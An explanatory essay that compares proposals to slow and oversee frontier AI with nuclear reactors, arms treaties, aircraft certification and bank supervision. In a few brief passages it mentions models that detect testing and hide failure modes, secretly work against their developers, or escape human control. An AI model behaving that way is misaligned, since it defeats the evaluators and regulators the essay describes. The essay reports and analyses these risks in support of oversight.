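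The probability of a fatal airline accident comes from counting past accidents and flights. In 2024, airlines had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights, or one in roughly six million. If one flight in ten crashed, there would be about 11,000 crashes a day. A 10% probability of an AI disaster is not based on such a count. Axios points out that, among researchers, the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

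The survey respondents also differ from the engineers in the story, who built the plane and would have tested its wings and engines. Most of the respondents had not built a frontier model, and nobody has tested the superintelligent systems that the question was about. A passenger who refuses to board also stays safe, whereas a world that gives up advanced AI still faces pandemics and wars that AI might have helped to prevent.

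These differences weaken the 10% estimate more than the argument. Suppose a passenger thinks there is only one chance in 100 that the engineers are right about a 10% risk of a crash, and that otherwise the plane is perfectly safe. The chance of a crash is still one in 1,000, thousands of times higher than on an ordinary flight. Nearly everyone would refuse to board and ask the airline to find out more. The argument holds as long as the AI researchers have a modest chance of being roughly right.

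On its own, this reasoning would turn almost any alarm from qualified people into a reason for a ban. In 1942 it would have stopped work on the atomic bomb because of a danger that did not exist. The physicists investigated the alarm until they had good grounds to dismiss it, which a passenger could not do if told that no investigation was possible.

In Russell's version of the comparison, the whole world boards a plane that takes off and never lands. It has to work perfectly for ever, "having never been tried or tested before", whereas an ordinary passenger needs a plane to work for only a few hours. This version better fits fears about losing control permanently, but it also assumes that nobody could land the plane after noticing a problem, which many people who are less worried about AI would dispute.

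### Häggström's taxi

On 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released its model GPT-5, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared the company's head, Sam Altman, to a taxi driver. In his scenario, a passenger is in the back seat with their two closest relatives when a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver asks whether to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Humanity survived the release of GPT-5, but even if the risk had been 1%, it would be expected to survive 99 times in 100.

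Unlike most people who make such comparisons, Häggström lists the differences himself. The risk in the taxi is known, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are far greater with AI, both in the good the model could do and in the eight billion lives that might be lost. And the driver asks the passengers for permission, whereas Altman has asked hardly anyone. Häggström thinks all three differences oblige Altman to show even more restraint than the driver.

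He is clearly right about permission. He recognizes that no large project could go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto, so he asks for collective consent through elections in which well-informed voters consider the risks of AI. He is less clearly right about the unknown risk, because the true figure could be far below 1% as easily as above it.

A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. About 60 million people die each year, so an AI that halved the number of deaths would make up for that loss in under three years. The same reasoning would not justify the taxi's jump in Häggström's example, however many rides were counted. But the example also assumes that waiting takes only five minutes, because the bridge will come down again. If developers could have the same AI at a much lower risk by waiting five years, the right comparison is between the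 risk and five years of delay. If waiting would not make AI any safer, delay has no benefit. People who argue about the example are therefore often disagreeing about how much safety research could achieve during a delay.

Häggström would accept some risks, such as a traffic manoeuvre with a one in 10³⁰ chance of a fatal crash. A one in a million chance that GPT-5 kills everyone would mean 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses". He does not think this settles whether the risk is acceptable, since philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. He put his own at 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give his own number, but places it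 far below the current risk, which he judges to be over 10%.

He warns against applying a Faust parameter to each release separately. A 2% risk at every release compounds, so after 35 releases humanity is more likely extinct than alive. Aaronson's 2% covered continued AI development as a whole, so he would have to divide it among all the models that companies will ever release.

### When nobody can calculate the risk

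The reactor figure comes from a calculation, while the AI figure is an opinion. Engineers have watched pumps fail thousands of times, and they know most of the ways a lack of cooling leads to a meltdown. If they disagree about a reactor, they can find the step in the calculation where their numbers diverge. Two AI researchers who put the chance of disaster at 1% and 50% have no such calculation to compare. Nobody knows all the ways an advanced model could go wrong, and a model that detected that it was being tested could hide some of them. Dividing one figure by the other therefore gives a ratio that looks more precise than it is.

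AI companies have used this difference to argue against the nuclear standard, since they could not meet a rule requiring them to prove their systems safe with high confidence. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) replied that this is the companies' own fault, because they chose a kind of technology that nobody can prove safe with such confidence. He told a story about an aviation industry that gave up on aeroplanes and bred larger and larger birds to carry passengers. When the breeders applied for a certificate, the regulator pointed out that in every test the birds had eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean. It told the breeders to come back when they could prove the birds safe, but they lobbied Congress to abolish the rules instead.

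Russell's reply is a strong answer to the claim that an unknown risk is acceptable. No regulator would license a reactor on the grounds that its designer had no idea how often it would melt down. Häggström likewise thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. The birds, however, had failed their tests, whereas no existing test would settle whether AI poses the worst dangers. A rule that demands proof of safety could then keep out a safe technology as well as a dangerous one.

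The nuclear industry itself began without a calculated risk of disaster. America's first full-scale commercial power plant opened in 1957, the first large study of reactor risk appeared in 1975, and the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. In the early years regulators relied on containment buildings, backup systems and large safety margins, and preferred sites away from cities. They could limit the damage from an accident without knowing its probability. This precedent gives some support to both sides, because it shows that a technology can start without a calculated risk, but also that regulators demanded strong precautions while they lacked one.

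### When caution costs lives

Other people draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power. They think fear and regulation held back one of the safest sources of energy, and that the coal burned in its place killed far more people than reactors did. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, called the failure to build more nuclear plants perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in the West in his lifetime, and he warns against repeating it with AI.

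The figures on deaths are striking. Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, compares how many people die from accidents and air pollution for every terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year:

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
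| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and about 2,300 from Fukushima, nearly all of the latter from the stress and disruption of the evacuation. Critics object that Chernobyl's radiation will cause many more deaths from cancer. The World Health Organization has estimated up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed, and some researchers expect as many as 60,000 across Europe. Even 60,000 deaths would raise the nuclear figure only to about 0.6, still well below that of natural gas, so the ranking holds at least in comparison with fossil fuels.

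Germany's response to Fukushima is close to a test of the harm excessive caution can do. The government closed about half of the country's nuclear capacity within a few years and planned to close the rest. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data to estimate how plants would have run without these closures. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the closures cost around $12 billion a year in total, far more than even high estimates of the savings from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste.

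The economists inferred those 1,100 deaths from the extra pollution and from earlier research on how pollution affects mortality, so the true number could be considerably higher or lower. Supporters of the closures point out that Germany could have shut its coal plants first, which makes coal policy partly responsible for the deaths. Some add that the promise to abandon nuclear power helped win support for wind and solar. If so, Germany might have built fewer wind turbines if it had kept more reactors.

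The claim that fear stopped nuclear power is only partly true. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety rules did make plants more expensive, and it approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. But American utilities began canceling orders before the Three Mile Island accident, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and interest rates rose. Some of the caution that critics complain about also helped produce the low death rate they cite. At Three Mile Island, for example, the containment building kept nearly all of the radioactive material inside.

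The German case is relevant to AI because it shows that a safety standard can lead to more deaths if it ignores what people will use instead. This is an objection to Russell, who assumes in his argument that a very strict nuclear standard is obviously right. If regulators had insisted on a meltdown risk of one in ten million and utilities had burned coal as a result, more people would probably have died. Regulators need to count the deaths from both soot and radiation, even though radiation frightens people more.

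AI regulation would repeat the mistake if the delay did more harm than it prevented, as the switch from nuclear power to coal did. People could suffer from diseases that AI would have helped to cure, or from accidents that it would have prevented. Those losses could be large, but the case for German reactors was much better documented. Germany's plants had run for decades, and doctors had long known that coal smoke kills. Even the worst reactor accident would have been survivable for humanity, though terrible for a region. Superintelligent AI has no comparable record, and estimates of the lives it would save come largely from the people building it. The German comparison works much better for narrower AI systems already in use, such as a program that reads X-rays, because hospitals can compare its errors with those of the doctors who would otherwise do the work.

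## Control rods and arms treaties in the argument over slowing AI

People who want to slow AI development have compared the task to controlling a nuclear chain reaction. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the American government to support an international framework for slowing the technology down. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He concluded that people must coordinate to slow the race if they want to survive.

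Gao was talking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed slowing this process with a legally required waiting period, which he compared to a reactor's control rod. Michael Parekh, who writes an AI industry newsletter, illustrated the proposal with an animation of Amodei lowering control rods into a loop of AI automation.

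The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that after training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research on improving future models. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it may still use the new model for security and safety work once it has cleared the model for internal use. The restriction does not cover older models. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that he thinks even a limited delay is enough to prevent a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

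### How a reactor stays controllable

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape, other materials absorb some, and the rest split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, runs steadily if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1.

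How fast it grows also depends on the time between generations, l. A period of t seconds contains t/l generations, so N₀ neutrons at the start become

N(t) = N₀ × k^(t/l).

When k is only slightly above 1, this is very nearly N₀ × e^(t/T), where

T = l/(k − 1).

T is the time the reaction takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. Suppose k is 1.001 and a generation lasts 0.0001 seconds, a plausible figure for neutrons that emerge at the moment of fission. T is then 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1 seconds. The power would rise about 22,000-fold in one second, too fast for anyone to push a control rod into the core.

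Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons arrive late. In uranium fuel, fragments of the split nuclei release about 0.65% of the neutrons, on average about 13 seconds after the fission. Averaged over all neutrons, the delay is 0.0065 × 13, or roughly 0.085 seconds, which makes the average generation more than 800 times longer. With k still at 1.001, T becomes about 85 seconds, though a fuller calculation gives a slightly shorter time, still over a minute. The power now grows by about 1% a second, which leaves plenty of time to react. When the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, its power doubled about every two minutes, and a colleague could control it by moving a rod by hand.

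Control rods contain a neutron-absorbing material such as boron or cadmium. Operators lower k by pushing the rods in and raise it by pulling them out. Without the delayed neutrons, they would not have time to make these adjustments.

The delay helps only while the reaction cannot grow without the late neutrons. At k = 1.01, the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, have a multiplication factor of about 1.003 (1.01 × 0.9935) on their own, so the reaction can grow without the late ones, and T falls to about 0.03 seconds. The Chernobyl reactor passed this threshold in 1986, after its operators inserted control rods whose graphite tips at first raised k in part of the core.

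### What a waiting period would change

In the most natural mapping, neutrons correspond to improvements in AI's ability to do AI research. A generation is the step from one model to the next one it helps build, and k is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. If k is above 1, progress accelerates. If it is below 1, each model still helps build the next, but the gains shrink and the acceleration fades. Gao's "runaway" reaction requires k to stay above 1 for many generations, and nobody has shown that it would.

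A waiting period acts more like delayed neutrons than like the control rods Amodei compares it to, because it lengthens l, the time between generations, without lowering k, the multiplication factor per generation. A model that waits 14 days before joining the research can contribute as much to its successor as it would have without the wait. If k is 1.5, five generations multiply the original improvement by 7.6, whether they take five months or five years. Operators can stop a reactor by inserting the rods far enough to bring k below 1, which no waiting period can do, however long it is.

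A limit on the computing power a company may give its models for research on their successors would be closer to a control rod. Amodei's other proposals include capability thresholds beyond which a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security. These resemble the system that automatically shuts down a reactor when an instrument shows a dangerous reading.

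The waiting period does set a ceiling on speed. If each model has to wait before it helps with the next, a chain of such models can have at most 365/14, or about 26, generations a year under Anthropic's rule. A 60-day wait allows six and a 90-day wait four. The effect depends on how long companies would otherwise need for a generation:

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
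|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 a year | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 days | 37 a year | 15 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 1 day | 365 a year | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

These figures assume that work on the next model stops during the wait, so they exaggerate the slowdown. Even so, a 14-day wait makes little difference to a company that takes three months over each model, but it would make an enormous difference if AI shortened that to a day. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* predicts that innovation will speed up "from months to literally seconds". This is hard to believe of any process that includes training a large model, but if it happened, even Anthropic's short wait would slow development greatly. The rule is better understood as insurance against a sudden acceleration than as a way of slowing today's progress.

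Amodei also wants time for safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that preceded his proposal, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A company would need 26 generations to accumulate one extra year at the 14 days per generation in Anthropic's own version, but four to six at the 60 to 90 days in the legal version. At the current pace, only the legal version could therefore produce the delay he asked for within a few years.

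### Older models, missing instruments and rivals

Anthropic's older models and human researchers can keep improving the next model while the newest one waits. They correspond to the prompt neutrons, and the wait resembles the delayed neutrons only if they cannot sustain growth alone. According to The Straits Times, the research organisation METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If so, they would improve at a little over half the current speed without that help. Keeping the newest model out of the research for two weeks removes only its advantage over its predecessor. That advantage may be small today, but it would matter a great deal if one model were suddenly much better at research than the last.

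A reactor operator can read the neutron count and calculate k from how fast it changes. AI developers have no such instrument, and the available measurements disagree. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. By METR's figure, the speed of improvement had less than doubled. More code evidently doesn't bring a proportional improvement in models, and neither number is k, because neither measures how much one model's gain adds to the next's.

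Under the rule, someone must also decide when a model is significantly more capable than its predecessors. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred pacing to a pause. A company could release ten modest improvements instead of one large one, each too small to trigger the wait. Regulators could add up the improvements since the last wait, but they would still need an agreed scale for doing so.

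A reactor's operators lose nothing to neighbouring plants when they lower the rods, but an AI company that waits may lose its lead. Suppose two equal companies need 90 days per generation and one of them stops all work during each wait. In a year it falls behind by about 49 days with 14-day waits, and by about 146 with 60-day waits. The real loss would be smaller, since work continues during the wait. Mathur reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. These figures help to explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and recommends 60 to 90 for everybody.

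It is unclear whether everybody would comply with a slowdown. In June, a sceptic quoted by Scientific American said that, leaving China aside, Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay, but Aditya Sinha points out in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* that none of them named a rate of progress they would accept. Critics also suspect that pacing would benefit the companies already ahead.

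### Treaties that limited what governments could see

The control-rod analogy doesn't address how to deal with rivals, so people who want to slow AI turn to arms control. In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told CNN that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal. He argued that competitors can cooperate because hostile countries "found ways to stabilize aspects of the nuclear arms race" during the Cold War (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*).

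Amodei's September essay suggested a more specific precedent for a speed limit, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1972 the two governments froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, counting both silos on land and tubes in submarines. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide the launchers from them. SALT did not disarm either country, although the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, in *Devlerden yapay zekaya "acil" fren çağrısı*, described the idea as an agreement resembling nuclear disarmament.

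Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the 1972 agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries fitted several to each missile, so the number of warheads rose steeply while the number of launchers stayed within the limits. The governments had stabilised the number of launchers, which they could count, but much of the competition moved to warheads.

The test ban of 1963 shows the same pattern. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Sinha's explanation, that the treaty "banned only what could be seen", is nearly right. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions, but experts could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. To settle doubtful cases, the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet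 leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered no more than three.

The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did not end testing. About three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground, most of them after 1963. France and China never signed, and both continued to explode bombs in the atmosphere, China until 1980. But American officials also paid for research on detecting explosions. This work made seismologists much better at it and expanded what inspectors could verify. When governments negotiated a ban on all tests in the 1990s, they planned a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories.

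Voluntary restraint did not last as long. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but no treaty bound them. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Anthropic's public 14-day promise has a similar weakness, although the company would at least risk embarrassment by breaking it.

Clark is right that rivals have limited a dangerous competition before, but they did it slowly. Negotiators needed almost five years for the test ban and two and a half for the first SALT agreements. In September Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet. If that forecast is even roughly correct, a treaty that took as long to negotiate as SALT would come too late to prevent the danger.

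### What an inspector could count

Satellites can find a data centre, the AI equivalent of a missile silo, by its size, cooling equipment and power supply, but they cannot show what the chips inside are doing. Sinha points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. He concludes that a limit on the rate of self-improvement requires "a speedometer nobody has built".

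People who think verification is possible want to inspect how AI models are trained. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips should occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of how they trained each large model, and inspectors could check the records against the snapshots. Governments would also have to track who owns the chips, since developers could avoid inspection by using a secret data centre. Shavit's method could help inspectors detect large forbidden training runs. It is less suited to detecting self-improvement, because a model can contribute a better algorithm without using many chips.

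The history of SALT is a reason to be cautious about counting chips alone. If governments limited chips, companies would work harder to get more from each one, much as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile under SALT. Amodei concedes that companies may find ways around limits on inputs.

Later arms treaties used on-site inspectors as well as satellites. Under a 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived near a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and monitored what came out of its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. These inspections are a better precedent than SALT for Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators in every frontier company. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he calls such evaluators the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable,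 and thinks they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

Evaluators like these could check a waiting period much more easily than a rate of progress. Sinha wrote his criticism in September, before Amodei proposed the wait, which answers part of it because evaluators can count days even though they have no way to measure the speed of progress. They would need to know when training ended, who had permission to use the model and what they used it for. The last of these is the hardest to judge, because a programmer might use the new model to repair software for a safety project, and the same software might later train a more capable model.

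Evaluators also need the access that companies have promised them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that companies do good by letting evaluators in, but don't give them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Missile factories had secrets too, and the 1987 treaty dealt with them by specifying in detail what inspectors could examine. The same approach could work for an AI company, though its evaluators would have a harder job than the inspectors at Votkinsk, who only had to recognise a missile of a forbidden type.

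Extending the arrangement to China would be harder still. The Council on Foreign Relations calls Anthropic's proposal an "extremely complex process of AI arms control" and quotes the company's statement that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in several countries. In 1987 each superpower admitted the other's inspectors because it could send its own. An American company that wanted to send evaluators to a Chinese laboratory would presumably have to accept Chinese evaluators in return, and American officials already worry about the theft of AI models.

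### The all-or-nothing objection

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can make people think in all-or-nothing terms. A country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't, but AI capabilities come in degrees, and the same model can help a biologist find a drug and a criminal break into a bank. People who think of AI as a bomb may consider only getting it first or banning it.

Donald Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead in AI that "nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express compares these remarks with a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which models a race between two players. Each player weighs the advantage of winning against the cost of losing control, without knowing whether the prize exists. The larger they believe the winner's advantage to be, the fewer situations there are in which any agreement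 is rational for them, so treating the prize as everything helps to bring about a race.

Alex Zhao, another OpenAI researcher who signed the July petition, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. He warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The project's history supports his warning. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience.

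The objection is much weaker against the comparison with treaties, because the agreements that governments reached were partial: a hotline between Washington and Moscow in June 1963, the test ban weeks later, and limits on launchers in 1972. The United States had proposed something close to all or nothing in 1946, with international control of every dangerous use of atomic energy, after which it would give up its own bombs, but the Soviet Union refused. Amodei's plan for cooperation with China is also graded. Its four levels run from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, with the speed limit on self-improvement at the third. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is roughly the stage that Washington and Moscow had reached with the hotline.

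Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would want a pause if all the relevant parties joined. The question is fair, because a treaty that bound China would remove the concern about authoritarian states but leave Amodei's other reasons, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

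Partial agreements also left much of the danger in place. By the mid-1980s, after more than two decades of arms control, the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, and people survived partly because nobody used them. Those who expect that a single AI system could permanently escape human control think that slowing the race would only postpone the disaster, unless researchers learn to control such systems in the meantime. People have more reason to be satisfied with partial measures, such as a hotline, inspectors and a 60-day wait, if they expect smaller failures first that developers can learn from.

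## Aviation, medicines and banking: who checks that a product is safe

A government can control a dangerous product by keeping it off the market until somebody has checked that it is safe. Governments already regulate airliners and medicines this way, and in June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed something similar for frontier AI models. His example was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

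Under the proposal, a qualified outsider would test the models that take the most computing power to train. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, and companies would have to report safety incidents promptly. Amodei expects the comparison with aircraft to hold only for now. If AI came to threaten humanity as a whole, he would compare it with nuclear material that could be used in a weapon and would want stricter rules.

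The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) objects that AI companies welcome regulation only if they have designed it themselves. But aviation regulation began in much the same way. Congress passed the first federal air safety law in 1926 largely because the industry had asked for it, as companies believed the public would not fly until the government set standards. A company's support for a law is therefore poor evidence that the law is bad.

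### How an aircraft gets permission to fly

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new type of airliner first agrees with the FAA on which rules the design must meet. If the design has features the rules don't cover, the FAA adds special conditions. The manufacturer then must show that the aircraft meets each rule, using calculations, ground tests and test flights. For instance, the wings must hold for three seconds under one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service, and everyone on board must be able to get out in 90 seconds through half the exits. The process usually takes five to nine years. After approving the design, the FAA can still order repairs to every aircraft of that type, or ground them all.

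No single fault in an aircraft's systems may cause a catastrophe, and any combination of faults that could cause one must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. That number came from experience. Airliners used to have a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and faulty systems caused roughly one in ten of those. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, so each was allowed

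(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) / 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, because an investigator may have to blame the regulator. The NTSB can't make rules, but it publishes its findings and recommends changes, which the FAA may reject. After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB wanted aircraft to carry a system that could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision. By September 2026, the FAA had not agreed to require it (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The NTSB could not overrule the FAA, but it could embarrass it in public, and it judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to safety recommendations unacceptable.

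Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 how the risk of dying on a commercial flight has changed worldwide:

| Period | One passenger death for every |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings |

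The risk fell by a factor of almost 40. Certification doesn't account for the whole drop, since engines, radar, weather forecasts and pilot training also improved. But the drop helps explain why people want to copy the system. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, says in AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

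### The Boeing 737 MAX

The last row of the table includes two crashes that critics of AI companies often bring up. In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more fuel-efficient engines. The following summer American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, was about to order hundreds of these planes. Boeing dropped the idea of designing a new aircraft and instead put new engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967.

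The engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in certain steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that tilted part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down in normal flight, and again after the pilots corrected it.

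Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required such training. MCAS, a powerful new system in the controls, might have led the FAA to demand it, and Boeing persuaded the agency to leave the system out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing's own employees did much of the certification on the FAA's behalf. American regulators had delegated work like this for decades, but since 2009 Boeing rather than the FAA had chosen the people who did it, and they answered to Boeing's managers. During development Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Congressional investigators later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and considered the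 result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in four seconds, and did not tell the FAA about the test.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In December the FAA estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. By then Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 MAXs. Regulators then grounded the aircraft around the world, and it did not carry passengers in the United States again until the end of 2020.

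Kelber, in *Boeing zeigt, wo der moderne Kapitalismus versagt*, blames managers who cared mostly about profit. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* calls the Boeing 737 MAX a clear precedent for self-regulation failing under competitive pressure, and argues that AI companies face even more pressure.

Competitive pressure is present in both cases. But Boeing and Airbus also competed hard during the decades when flying became much safer, so competition alone does not explain the crashes. The difference seems to be that the pressure reached the people who were supposed to check for safety. Boeing faced binding rules and an agency that could ground its aircraft, and it still kept important facts from that agency. If this can happen under the FAA, a purely voluntary system is likely to do worse.

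Engineers knew that a critical system should not depend on one sensor, so an independent reviewer with the full documents would probably have objected. An outsider can likewise catch an AI company hiding a bad test result, but independence doesn't help much if nobody yet understands the danger.

Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, distrusts self-regulation because Meta introduced its own oversight around 2018 while concealing evidence of harm to children, as trials later revealed. In *Slippery slop*, she accuses Amodei of wanting to let AI companies police themselves. Her accusation leaves out his June proposal, which would let the government block a model, and her own list also includes mandatory testing. Her description fits the current situation better than it fits his essay. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye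 oversight* that AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled by 30 November. Until Congress acts, companies decide for themselves whom to let in.

### Supervisors inside the bank

Amodei wants outside evaluators in every frontier AI company. In September he promised that Anthropic would admit them and give them almost the same access as employees. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. As a precedent, Amodei mentioned banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

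Anthropic began in October with six people from the nonprofit METR. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, but customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will look into whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of what Sam Altman had promised, which was to match Anthropic. The arrangements differ from bank supervision in several ways:

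| | Examiners at a large American bank | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The government | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Size of the team | Often dozens | Six | Six, for four months |
| What they may publish | Very little, because findings are confidential | Their own findings, with narrowly defined redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
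| Power to order changes | Yes | None | None |

The AI evaluators have more freedom to publish than the examiners. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned something like Boeing's simulator test, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions, unless it could establish the information independently.

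In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He thinks the comparison with banks works against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and procedures developed over decades. He is right about the numbers, but having many examiners doesn't guarantee much. In 2012 one American regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, and traders in the bank's London office still lost more than $6 billion before anybody stopped them.

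The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows another weakness. The bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks, and the Federal Reserve admitted afterwards that supervisors had not forced the bank to act. METR and Apollo cannot force a company to act, so they depend on publicity and the company's fear of it.

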